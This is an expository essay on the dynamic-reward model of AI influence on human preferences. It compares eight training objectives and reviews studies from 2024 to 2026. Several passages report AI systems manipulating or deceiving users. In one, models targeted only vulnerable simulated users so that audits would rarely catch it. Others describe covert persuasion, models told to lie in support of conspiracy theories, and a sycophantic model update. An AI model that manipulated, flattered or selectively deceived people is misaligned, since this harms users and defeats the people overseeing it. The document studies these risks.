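Carroll and colleagues compare this to *strategic voting*, in which people report whatever preferences will get them the result they want. If natural Bob can raise his r to prevent the influence, influenced Bob can raise his 100 to bring it back. Natural Bob would then have to raise r again, and the numbers would grow without limit.

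This is a good reply to anyone who adjusts the rewards until the preferred policy wins. It is hard to believe that one exposure to a conspiracy theory becomes about 190 times as bad because the system plans for a year instead of three days. Natural Bob's original numbers already account for the length of the plan, since he gives −100 to each further day of conspiracy theories. The system ignores those later penalties because it stops using his reward function after the first step. The problem therefore seems to be the choice of U, and changing r only hides it.

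A common scale can lead to strange results even when no self exaggerates its ratings. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which both selves want the AI to do nothing, but one rates everything higher. A system that adds up the current rewards will influence the person to keep them in the higher-rating self, which neither self wants.

But the strategic-voting reply doesn't show that correct rewards would be the same for Bob and Diana. If a reward measures something like how well a person's life is going, neither version of Bob can raise it just by wanting to win. Someone who holds this view can consistently say that influenced Bob's life is going badly and that he is wrong to rate it at 100.

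Whether this defeats Claim 1 depends on the definition of a true reward. One definition always gives the right behaviour the highest total. True rewards then differ whenever the right answers differ, but nobody can fill in the table without already knowing those answers. Another kind of definition is independent of the right answers, such as how satisfied the person feels. Influenced Bob might then feel exactly as satisfied as energized Diana, and natural Bob exactly as annoyed as tired Diana. The two cases would match again, and anyone who still wanted to treat them differently would need a reason other than the rewards.

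Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could obtain a person's true reward function even if it exists. A learning method would have to correct for every bias and change in the person's feedback, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the right corrections can't be worked out from behaviour alone. Or the person would have to give feedback from a state of mind free of such errors. The philosopher Roderick Firth, who based ethics on the reactions of an ideal observer, thought this observer would have to be omniscient.

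## Eight candidate objectives and the behaviour each selects, 2024

A designer who can't identify the right objective from the model still has to choose one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight candidates for U, the notion of optimality. Six resemble objectives that researchers had already used, mostly without stating them, and two were new. None worked well in every case. Some gave the AI an incentive to change people in ways they might not want, and the others restricted the AI so much that it often did nothing.

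### Measuring influence against inaction

To say that an AI influenced someone, we need to know how that person would have developed otherwise. Carroll and colleagues assume that there is an *inaction policy*, under which the AI always does nothing. If θ₀, θ₁, … are the person's cognitive states over time, a policy π *influences* the person when

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction).

Bob stays in his natural state if the AI does nothing, so turning him into a conspiracy theorist counts as influence. An objective creates an *incentive* for influence if all its optimal policies influence the person.

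This definition is broader than earlier ones based on causal diagrams because it includes side effects. Suppose we reward a system only for acting at random, and random recommendations happen to change people's tastes. The system gets no reward for this change, but it still has an incentive for influence under this definition because the best policy changes people's tastes. The definition also doesn't treat influence as bad. People use a tutor or a therapy chatbot partly because they want it to change them.

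### The eight formulas

Let rₜ(θ) be the reward that the person in cognitive state θ gives to step t, whatever state they are actually in at that step. With H steps in total, the AI picks the policy with the highest expected value of one of these scores:

| Objective | Score |
|---|---|
| real-time reward | Σ rₜ(θₜ) |
| final reward | Σ rₜ(θ_H) |
| initial reward | Σ rₜ(θ₀) |
| natural-shifts reward | Σ Σ P(θₜ = θ given inaction) × rₜ(θ), summed over steps and cognitive states |
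| constrained real-time reward | Σ rₜ(θₜ), using only policies that don't influence the person |
| myopic reward | rₜ(θₜ) for the present step alone |
| privileged reward | Σ rₜ(θ\*), for one chosen cognitive state θ\* |
| ParetoUD | no single sum; two conditions, given below |

Each objective has some appeal. Real-time reward lets people judge each moment as they live through it. Final reward relies on hindsight, since people often understand better afterwards what they wanted. Initial reward ignores all later changes in the person, which might seem to remove any reason for the AI to cause them. Natural-shifts reward allows the person to develop, but only as they would have without the AI.

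Constrained real-time reward forbids the system from influencing the person and, within that limit, serves the preferences they have at each step. A myopic system optimizes only for the next step, so it can't make long plans to change anyone. Privileged reward judges outcomes by the preferences of one cognitive state, which may be an idealized one that the person will never reach.

ParetoUD is one of the two new objectives. "UD" stands for *unambiguous desirability*, which means that every self the person could become rates the policy at least as highly as inaction:

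E[ Σ rₜ(θ) | π ] ≥ E[ Σ rₜ(θ) | inaction ] for every θ.

Among the policies that pass, the AI must choose one that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for all the others. Inaction always passes the first condition, so the AI always has a policy to choose.

### Bob over three steps

Natural Bob gives 10 to being left alone and −100 to being shown conspiracy theories, and influenced Bob gives them −100 and 100. The AI starts with natural Bob and has three steps.

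| Objective | Always do nothing | Always influence | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| real-time | 30 | 100 | influence |
| final | 30 | 300 | influence |
| initial | 30 | −300 | nothing |
| natural-shifts | 30 | −300 | nothing |
| constrained real-time | 30 | forbidden | nothing |
| myopic, at the first step | 10 | −100 | nothing |
| privileged, θ\* = natural Bob | 30 | −300 | nothing |
| privileged, θ\* = influenced Bob | −300 | 300 | influence |
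| ParetoUD | passes | fails, since natural Bob prefers 30 to −300 | nothing |

Under real-time reward, the AI loses reward at first because Bob objects to being influenced, but it makes up the loss later. Under final reward there is no initial loss, because the influenced Bob also evaluates the first step and gives it 100. With only one step, real-time reward would favour leaving Bob alone (10, versus −100 for influencing him), but final reward would still favour influencing him (100, versus 10 for leaving him alone).

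Initial and myopic reward are among the objectives that seem to do well by leaving Bob alone, but they leave him alone only because he starts in his natural state. If the AI meets him after he has become a conspiracy theorist, it will keep showing him the material under either objective. Under initial reward, if Bob somehow recovered, the AI would convert him again. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob for new feedback might not help, since a conspiracy theorist will probably ask for more conspiracy theories.

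Another hypothetical example of lock-in involves a computer game in which a robot and a person make soup. The person can carry onions or plates, and comes to enjoy whichever job they do. If the person starts out caring only about plates, a robot using initial reward has a reason to keep them away from the onions, even when carrying one would raise the team's score, in case they come to enjoy it. A robot using real-time reward has the opposite incentive, because each soup needs three onions and only one plate. It could block the plates until the person learns to enjoy carrying onions.

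### A reluctant poet and a disappointed reader

Initial reward is unsafe in an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, although it looks safe in Bob's case. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he will hate being one.

Suppose ambitious Derek gives 10 points to each step he spends as a poet, while the unhappy poet gives it −10 (the only one of these figures that comes from the paper). Both give 0 to any other step. Encouragement makes Derek a poet from the next step on, and he returns to his old life and ambition if the assistant stops. Over three steps, constant encouragement earns 0 + 10 + 10 = 20 by initial reward and leaving him alone earns 0, so an assistant maximising initial reward makes him a poet. Judged by how he feels at each step,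 the same policy earns 0 − 10 − 10 = −20, and his losses would keep growing for as long as the assistant continued.

Natural-shifts reward has the same result, because Derek would have stayed ambitious if left alone. Both objectives lead to the change in Derek because they don't take it into account. They evaluate his life as a poet using the preferences he would have had without the change, rather than the ones he has now.

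Final reward leads to an odder policy. The assistant encourages Derek for two steps and does nothing on the last, so that he recovers his ambition in time to judge the whole period. This earns 20 points. If the assistant had kept encouraging him, he would have judged the period as an unhappy poet, and the score would have been −20.

An AI that optimises real-time reward, constrained real-time reward or ParetoUD leaves Derek alone. Carroll and colleagues rate this as the desirable outcome, though someone who thinks a great ambition matters more than contentment could disagree.

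Their other example is a recommender that can offer news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a better response at first, but it leaves the reader disillusioned with everything the system recommends. Say a normal reader gives 12 to clickbait and 10 to news, a disillusioned one gives 1 and 3, and disillusionment lasts. Over three steps:

| Objective | What the system offers | What the reader gets, by their rewards at the time |
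|---|---|---|
| initial, natural-shifts | clickbait every time | 12 + 1 + 1 = 14 |
| myopic | clickbait, then news twice | 12 + 3 + 3 = 18 |
| final, constrained real-time, ParetoUD | news every time | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| real-time | news twice, then clickbait | 10 + 10 + 12 = 32 |

Final and real-time reward, which led the system to convert Bob, do quite well for the reader, though real-time reward leads to clickbait at the end, once there is no future reward to lose. Initial, natural-shifts and myopic reward, which protected Bob, do badly for the reader. Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid the bad outcome for Bob, Derek and the reader, by selecting inaction in all three cases. Carroll and colleagues count offering the reader news as inaction.

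### Influence that every self accepts

ParetoUD can select policies other than inaction. Carroll and colleagues describe Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI can persuade Taylor to do either. The future cook prefers cooking and the future teacher prefers teaching, so no policy is best by every reward function. But all of Taylor's selves agree that staying stuck is the worst result. ParetoUD therefore rules out inaction and allows persuasion towards either career, without ranking the two.

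Such agreement may be rare, since a single self can veto a policy. Tired Diana vetoes every nudge. Even selves that would exist only if the AI behaved badly have a veto. Suppose the AI could teach Bob to check sources, which natural Bob would welcome and conspiracy-theorist Bob would hate. Because the AI *could* turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, that possible self's objection is enough to block the lesson.

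Agreement between selves isn't always reassuring, either. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can raise his target to three by making him anxious about dehydration, so that he drinks two. The original Charlie rates his present situation −1 and drinking two units 0, so he approves. The anxious Charlie rates drinking two units −5, because he misses his new target and is worried. ParetoUD still selects this influence, and Carroll and colleagues mark the result as hard to assess.

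It passes because the anxious Charlie compares two units with one, and two is closer to his target. His worry lowers his rating of both by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the comparison. No self judges whether it would be better not to be anxious. Real-time reward does include the worry, and under that objective the AI leaves Charlie alone.

### Why changing the horizon doesn't solve it

An AI's *horizon* is the number of steps over which it adds up rewards. Bob's case suggests keeping it short, because an AI that maximizes real-time reward converts him only when the horizon is at least three steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind in their Theorem 1, which covers a finite world without chance events where a person has two possible reward functions and one particular action permanently switches them from the first to the second.

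Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step over an endless run. Suppose some policy earns a higher r̄ after the change than any policy can earn if the change never happens. Then, by the theorem, every policy that maximizes real-time reward will change the person if the horizon is long enough.

The proof compares a one-time loss with a repeated gain. The AI needs a fixed number of steps to reach the point where it can change the person, and it bears any loss from doing so only once. From then on it gains an average of ε per step, or roughly εh over h steps, which exceeds any fixed loss once h is large enough.

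The gain can be small. If the AI loses 500 points by changing someone and then earns 11 points a day instead of 10, it makes up the loss after 500 days. But the theorem weights all days equally. If the AI multiplied rewards by 0.99 for each day of delay, the extra point a day would add up to at most 99 points, which would never make up for the 500 lost.

A short horizon prevents the AI from planning influence that takes many steps or is rewarded late. But it also makes the AI ignore later harms. In the clickbait example, a system that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. They warn that a horizon long enough to remove clickbait might also be long enough for the system to learn that it can make people addicted.

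In another constructed example, influence is worthwhile only over medium-length horizons. Doing nothing yields 1 point per step. Influence yields −10 points on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by a point each step and eventually becoming negative.

| Horizon | Doing nothing | Influence | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 | nothing |
| 6 | 6 | 10 | influence |
| 15 | 15 | 19 | influence |
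| 16 | 16 | 15 | nothing |

In a more contrived case, influence is best for every odd horizon and inaction for every even one. A designer who doesn't already know how influence affects reward over time can't tell whether lengthening the horizon will remove the incentive to influence or create one.

Even finding out a system's horizon can be difficult. In 2016, YouTube chose each video according to the predicted length of the user's whole session. Although the system picked one video at a time without planning ahead, the session's length depended on which videos came later. If the company keeps collecting data under the current system and retraining the prediction, each round improves the system's choices by taking its later choices into account. Carroll and colleagues show that this process follows the steps of a standard method for long-horizon reinforcement learning, and would reach the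 same policy if the predictions were accurate enough. They add that real recommenders are messier, partly because users and content keep changing.

### Selves without a common scale

Bob's real-time score is the sum of natural Bob's points and influenced Bob's points. Carroll and colleagues note that this assumes the two selves' ratings are comparable, which philosophers and economists dispute. It is worth working out how much each objective relies on it.

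Without a common scale, as in the comparison of Bob and Diana, we can replace any self's reward function R with cR + d, where c is positive and changes the scale, and d moves the zero point. That self will still prefer the same policies, provided the AI can't change the number of steps.

If we subtract 100 from both of influenced Bob's rewards, he gives −200 to being left alone and 0 to conspiracy theories. He still prefers the conspiracy theories by 200 points, so his preferences haven't changed. But over three steps, always influencing him now earns −100 + 0 + 0 = −100 by real-time reward, against 30 for doing nothing, so the AI leaves him alone. The choice under final reward also reverses, because always influencing him now earns 0 instead of 300, against 30 for doing nothing.

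A longer horizon won't reverse the real-time result again, because influenced Bob now earns 0 per step and natural Bob earns 10. The condition in Theorem 1 compares averages across two selves in the same way. Without a common zero point, whether a case meets that condition depends on how someone chose to write down the rewards. Adding a large enough number to the rewards of the self that influence creates could make any lasting change worthwhile.

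Natural-shifts reward and constrained real-time reward are less fragile. Under natural-shifts reward, the weight on each self depends only on what would happen under inaction. Moving a self's zero point therefore adds the same amount to every policy's score, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This also holds under constrained real-time reward, because every permitted policy leads to the same selves with the same probabilities.

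Rescaling the rewards can still change what both objectives select. Suppose Alice's tastes will change overnight in the same way whatever the assistant does, and it can give her one treat, worth 3 to her on Monday or 2 on Tuesday. Both objectives select Monday. If we double all of Tuesday's rewards, the treat is worth 4 on Tuesday and both select Tuesday, even though the doubling doesn't change what Alice prefers on either day.

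The remaining four objectives never add one self's rewards to another's. Initial and privileged reward use a single self's rewards throughout. Myopic reward compares actions at one step by the rewards of the person's self at that step. ParetoUD compares a policy with inaction by each self's preferences separately.

| Objective | Can a new zero point change the choice? | Can a new scale change it? |
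|---|---|---|
| real-time, final | yes | yes |
| natural-shifts, constrained real-time | no | yes |
| initial, myopic, privileged, ParetoUD | no | no |

Whether privileged reward is immune to the choice of scales depends on how θ\* is determined. If θ\* is a weighted average over several selves, like Pettigrew's, the result depends on the scale used for each self.

Anyone who rejects comparisons between selves might therefore consider only the objectives in the last row. But those objectives can't account for anything that affects all of a self's rewards equally, such as the anxious Charlie's constant worry, which shifts his zero point. Adding enough points to all his ratings to cancel the worry wouldn't change the behaviour that any of these objectives selects. Counting the worry as a reason against making him anxious requires comparing how the two Charlies feel, which Harsanyi thought possible.

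### The objectives behind common training methods

Companies' training methods imply something like one of the objectives on this list, though companies don't usually choose from it. Carroll and colleagues identify which one by asking whose judgement provides the reward for each step and over how many steps the system adds up rewards.

Training a recommender to maximise clicks over time resembles optimising real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Developers use something like initial reward if they learn what a person wants at the start and then train an assistant to satisfy those wants over long simulated conversations. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot whose user initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot might keep encouraging those patterns after the user would have started to question them.

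The usual method for language models is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. As *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it, people choose the better of two answers to a question, a reward model learns from these choices, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. The usual model of the choices is the Boltzmann formula with two options.

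RLHF resembles one of two objectives, depending on what counts as a step. If each token (a word or piece of one) is a step, RLHF resembles final reward, because people judge the answer after reading all of it, when it has already affected them. This gives the model an incentive to flatter them or sound authoritative along the way. If each whole answer is a step, RLHF is myopic, because the model maximises the reward for one step at a time. Both readings predict flattery, but only a system that maximises total reward over several turns has an incentive to flatter someone now so that they will be easier to please later.

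These comparisons rest on the strong assumptions that the system's record of the situation reveals the person's cognitive state, that different people's states change in the same way, and that training covers the states the system will meet in use. In ordinary RLHF, the people who rate answers are often not the people who later use the model, so any direct incentive is to influence the raters. If the assumptions fail, the reward model learns a mixture of many people's judgements at different times. Carroll and colleagues liken this to a privileged reward whose θ\* belongs to nobody, and see little reason to expect such an accidental mixture to be the right balance.

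Work from 2025 and 2026 covers several of the objectives. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for people's well-being, says that training favours answers that seem supportive in the moment, often by agreeing with the user, even when this makes later outcomes worse. This fits myopic reward. The paper also mentions a widely reported case in which a speculative late-night chat took over a user's life for days, while the assistant kept reinforcing a sense of progress and urgency. The case shows how short-term encouragement can add up to lasting influence without any long-term plan, though one case can't show that training was the cause.

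*InterMT* (2025) studies conversations that mix text and images, and tries two ways of modelling what people prefer. One compares possible replies at a given turn, and the other tries to capture a person's preference across the whole conversation. Training a system on the sum of turn-by-turn judgements would give something like real-time reward, while training it on a single judgement at the end would be closer to final reward. When developers choose what to ask raters, they are therefore partly choosing whether the person's self at each turn or at the end should judge.

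Personal assistants are harder to classify. *PEARL* (2026) trains a calendar assistant over many rounds and rewards it in each round for matching the user's decision to accept or decline events. This resembles real-time reward, but if the correct decisions are fixed before training, the assistant lacks the incentive real-time reward would create to change the user, because doing so can't raise its score. That incentive could arise if the assistant kept learning from live users whose decisions it affected.

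In experiments in 2024, models learned to manipulate simulated users. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) reports that the model had already had safety training, and that it behaved harmfully only rarely and towards particular users, including one whose stored profile mentioned a methamphetamine addiction.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalised assistants target a user's currently inferred preferences. If such an assistant plans ahead, it is using initial reward and restarting each time it updates its estimate of those preferences. In Carroll and colleagues' example, the assistant encourages Derek while he is ambitious and stops once he is an unhappy poet. Stopping lets him recover his ambition, so the assistant encourages him again, and the cycle could repeat indefinitely. Updating the target keeps the assistant from holding Derek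 in a life he hates, but the assistant can still send him back to it.

### What counts as doing nothing?

The definition of influence and three of the eight objectives depend on the inaction policy. What counts as inaction is often unclear for a real system, though it seems obvious in Bob's case. A social media feed, for example, has to show posts in some order. Carroll and colleagues list the baselines researchers have used to measure how a feed's algorithm affects people: the newest posts first, another recommender, random posts, or no platform at all. In their clickbait example, they treat news as inaction because a site ranked by users' votes would probably show it by default, and they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. *Constructive Alignment* argues that systems that structure how people interact are never neutral.

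The choice of what counts as inaction can reverse the result, even when Bob's rewards and the effects of each action stay the same. Suppose Bob's platform already shows him conspiracy theories by default, and we treat that default as inaction. Influenced Bob gives this policy 300 points over three steps and every other policy less, so he now vetoes every alternative, and ParetoUD selects the conspiracy theories. Constrained real-time reward selects them too, because leaving Bob alone would now count as influencing him. Natural-shifts reward scores the first step by natural Bob and the next two by influenced Bob, so its best policy leaves him alone once and then shows him the material twice, for 10 + 100 + 100 = 210.

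A related difficulty arises once a system has been in use for a while. If Alice's assistant has worked for her for a year, its doing nothing from now on is different from its never having existed, because she may have forgotten how to plan a meal. The first baseline counts the past year's influence as part of who she is, and the second requires guessing what she would be like without it.

Carroll and colleagues recommend more caution about influence where inaction is hard to define. But the two most cautious objectives on their list, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, can't be applied without a definition of inaction.

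## Evidence on how people's preferences move, 2024 to 2026

The dynamic-reward model assumes that people's reward functions change over time and that an AI's actions can change them. Since 2024, researchers have tested versions of both assumptions on thousands of people. The researchers could not observe reward functions directly, so they recorded choices, questionnaire answers, opinions, donations and ratings. Any of these can shift for reasons that have little to do with what a person wants, such as tiredness.

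### Asking the same question again

*Moral Change or Noise?* measured how consistently people make moral choices. Participants decided which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight features, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 of these choices per session, in up to five sessions over about two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and features shuffled so that people wouldn't remember them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

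For each repeated pair, the researchers counted how often a person departed from their most common answer. The average was between 6% and 20%, depending on the pair. People were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when there were more trade-offs. For comparison, someone who answered six showings by coin toss would depart from their more common answer about 34% of the time.

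This measure judges each answer against the person's majority answer, so it can't distinguish a considered change of mind from noise. Suppose someone chooses patient A both times in the first session, thinks it over at home, and chooses patient B all four times in the next two sessions. Two of the six answers, or 33%, differ from the majority answer, so this person looks about as unstable as the coin-tosser.

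The order of the answers contains more information. If a person chooses A with probability 0.9 every time, any two of their answers will disagree 18% of the time, whether given ten minutes or ten days apart. If that probability drops to 0.1 between two sessions, answers within a session will still disagree 18% of the time, but answers from different sessions will disagree 82% of the time. Disagreement within a session can therefore be used to estimate noise, and any extra disagreement between sessions suggests a change. Two showings per session are too few to judge one person this way, though one could combine many people's records. Even then, the change might come from better thinking or from boredom with the task.

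The researchers also looked for changes by fitting a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. They checked how often the models from two sessions agreed about new pairs, allowing for agreement by chance. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). They also split the participants into four groups at the median on both measures.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People | What changed over the sessions |
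|---|---|---|---|
| steadier | steadier | 147 | relied more on the features that mattered most to them |
| steadier | less steady | 49 | did the same, but started with a more complex model |
| less steady | steadier | 55 | little, and they kept weighing many features |
| less steady | less steady | 153 | kept weighing many features but changed their relative importance |

A median split puts about half of the participants in the less steady group on each measure, however steady people are overall. The groups are useful for comparing people, but they don't show how many people have unstable morals.

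People who relied on fewer features may have been tired or may have formed clearer views. Those who kept weighing many features may not have settled their views, or may have thought that such a serious decision deserved the effort. *Moral Change or Noise?* concludes that even repeated choices can't show why an individual changed. This is the same problem as separating planner from reward, but with real people.

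Participants who finished all five sessions also rated how much each feature had influenced them, but these ratings didn't always match their choices. The mismatch seems to have been greatest among people with the most stable answers, who relied on few features but reported that more had mattered.

People with less stable preferences were also harder to predict. Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were less steady on both measures than for people who were steadier on both. The gap was only 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's choices together, but that model made more errors in every group. Treating these errors as a failure of alignment assumes that the AI should match the person's next choice. If people chose carelessly in later sessions because they were tired, a model that failed to predict those choices might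 be a better guide to their moral views than one that predicted them.

### Values after a short conversation

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether ordinary help from a chatbot changes what people consider important. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for three strangers with real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay with a partner. After each piece of advice, participants filled in part of a standard questionnaire about their values.

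Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations already in the dilemma. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

The main score was the average rating of personal values, such as achievement and independence, minus the average rating of social values, such as tradition and care for others. Ratings ran from 1 to 6. After the conversation, this score had risen by 0.31 to 0.43 points more than in the comparison group, depending on the model (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, a small to medium effect). After the next dilemma, the difference was between −0.06 and 0.08 points, indistinguishable from zero. The shift lasted only minutes, since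 a typical participant finished the whole study in 29 minutes.

The score measures priorities, so a person can move towards personal values without caring any less about other people. Participants gave higher ratings to values such as achievement, while their ratings of concern for others changed little. The conversations also took about four minutes longer than reading the summary, so some of the effect may have come from the extra time spent thinking.

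In the dynamic-reward model's terms, these participants may have changed cognitive state and changed back within half an hour. If so, an assistant that updated its profile of a user at the end of each conversation would record priorities that were about to fade. Final reward has a similar weakness if the end of the conversation counts as the final step.

Rahman and colleagues compare the shift to a magnet briefly deflecting a compass. The comparison suggests that people's first answers showed their true preferences, a normative assumption the questionnaire can't test. A participant who usually neglects their own interests might have seen them more clearly during the conversation and then slipped back into an old habit. The quick return makes a passing influence seem more likely, but people can also fail to keep up a change for the better.

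### Covert and open persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether an AI can deliberately change people's opinions during everyday use. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters from three American states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks. In the covert group of 1,422, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It was to do so in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the topic fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end, people in one of these groups, which had 632 members, each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly challenged their view.

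| Movement towards the side the chatbot argued | Covert, over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| three-question opinion scale | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The 1-point shift was indistinguishable from zero. The covert effect on the three-question scale was barely statistically significant, and only in a test for movement in the expected direction.

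The effect was small partly because the chatbot rarely had an opening to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even though the researchers added features halfway through to encourage talk about economics. The chatbot's arguments were also passing remarks, which are much weaker than a conversation devoted to the subject. Even among people it did argue with because they were in the covert group, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

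We don't know from this experiment how long the larger effect lasts. The researchers measured the 21-point shift immediately after the conversation and cancelled a follow-up planned for four weeks later because the covert effect was so small. In an earlier test on the same service, participants who were paid to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it became more positive about it by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later.

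Changing a survey answer takes little effort, so changes in behaviour are stronger evidence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people for *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026). Their AI systems were consistently more persuasive than expert humans, including professional canvassers and debaters who had competed at world championships. In one experiment, AI was nearly three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. Its advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and length.

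These results support the assumption that AI can change what people say they want and what they do, at least for a while. They show less clearly whether AI does this by changing people's preferences or their beliefs. Someone who hears that a basic income wouldn't discourage work may start to support it while valuing work as much as before. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, this could count as a change in the person's reward function, because the reward function includes whatever the learning method can't separate from preferences.

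The size of a shift also doesn't show whether the influence was acceptable. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The covert chatbot gave reasons but hid its purpose. Someone who objects to hidden purposes could condemn the 1-point shift and accept the 21-point one. Velez and colleagues score both shifts as movement towards the side the chatbot argued, regardless of whether the person learned something or just gave in, or whether basic income is a good idea.

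Both the values study and the basic-income experiment also needed a baseline for measuring influence, much as Carroll and colleagues had to choose an inaction policy. The comparison group read AI-written text in the values study and used an ordinary chatbot in the basic-income experiment. The basic-income experiment therefore can't detect a change in opinion that an ordinary chatbot causes equally in everyone, because that change would appear in every group and cancel out.

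### When people approve of the influence

Carroll and colleagues' Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist and approves of the change. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested something similar on 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The models could substantially raise or lower belief. People who heard the case for the theory rated the model as more informative and more collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than people who heard the case against it.

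If the researchers had used approval to decide which influence was better, they would have chosen the wrong one. They could tell because they could also check whether the claims were true. There is no such check for Alice's burger. Later corrections reversed the effect on the participants, so they were also easier to help than Bob might be. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories.

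Approval matters because developers use it in training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* reports 2024 experiments in which models learned to manipulate even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to it. The models identified those users and behaved properly with everyone else. If a model manipulated every vulnerable user and nobody else, an auditor who read 100 random conversations would find two cases on average, but would find none 13% of the time. The experiments measured how models behaved towards simulated users, and the researchers had decided beforehand which users counted as vulnerable.

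A milder problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, so OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, the update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests and users in a small trial seemed to like it, though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. By withdrawing the update, OpenAI judged that those favourable results were the wrong standard for assessing it. The episode shows that the model's behaviour changed, but it doesn't show whether the flattery changed what users wanted.

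In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, Claude's developer, at the time. To protect users' privacy, the team had language models read and classify the conversations.

They say that a person's value judgement is distorted if it is not authentic to that person's own values. A conversation rarely reveals those values, so they mainly measured *value judgement distortion potential*, which arises when people hand moral judgements over to the AI. They used four levels:

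- *None:* the AI helps the user clarify their own values and offers several perspectives.
- *Mild:* the user sometimes asks for the AI's opinion but keeps the final say.
- *Moderate:* the user regularly relies on the AI to say what is right or wrong, for example by asking it whether they are a good person.
- *Severe:* the user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI.

Severe cases made up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have 10,000 to 100,000 of them. In many of the moderate and severe cases, users asked for verdicts on a partner or relative, and they rarely disagreed with the answer.

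The classifier's ratings, which also covered other kinds of distortion, were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time. This test is fairly lenient because there are only four levels, and two raters choosing at random would pass it 62.5% of the time. So the figures give only a rough idea of how common the pattern is.

The classification also reflects a view of how people should form values. Sharma and colleagues hold that each person must discover their values for themselves, so an AI that gives its own verdict creates a risk even if the verdict is wise. This resembles Elster's requirement that desires be autonomous. Someone who thinks people often form good values by taking advice might place many of the same conversations at a lower level. Sharma and colleagues accept that relying on someone else's judgement isn't always harmful, which is one reason they distinguish potential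 from actual distortion.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgements received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This doesn't prove that users preferred to have the AI judge for them, because nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. The researchers also tested a *preference model*, which scores answers during training, on 360 invented conversations. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't much change the share that encouraged this kind of reliance, so the model scored such answers less favourably than the users' ratings might suggest.

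The researchers looked for signs of actual distortion, such as regret. In 0.018% of the conversations in the main sample, users appeared to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI had written and then saying it wasn't really them. They found no cases of actually distorted value judgements in that sample. They warn that people may feel regret without going back to tell the chatbot, or may not notice for years.

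Regret is also an imperfect sign when people do express it. Someone may regret a message because it ended a relationship, even if it said exactly what they felt at the time. And if a conversation changed someone's values completely, they might have no reason to regret it under their new values, just as influenced Bob would give it a thumbs-up.

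## Standards proposed for telling good preference change from bad

Some changes in what people want are plainly good for them, as when someone recovers from an addiction and stops missing the drug. It is harder to explain what makes such a change better than Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have proposed standards for this. Bob and Diana are a useful test of each standard because their cases share the same four reward values. A standard that supports leaving Bob alone but letting the trainer nudge Diana must therefore use information about them beyond those values.

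### What a better-informed self would want

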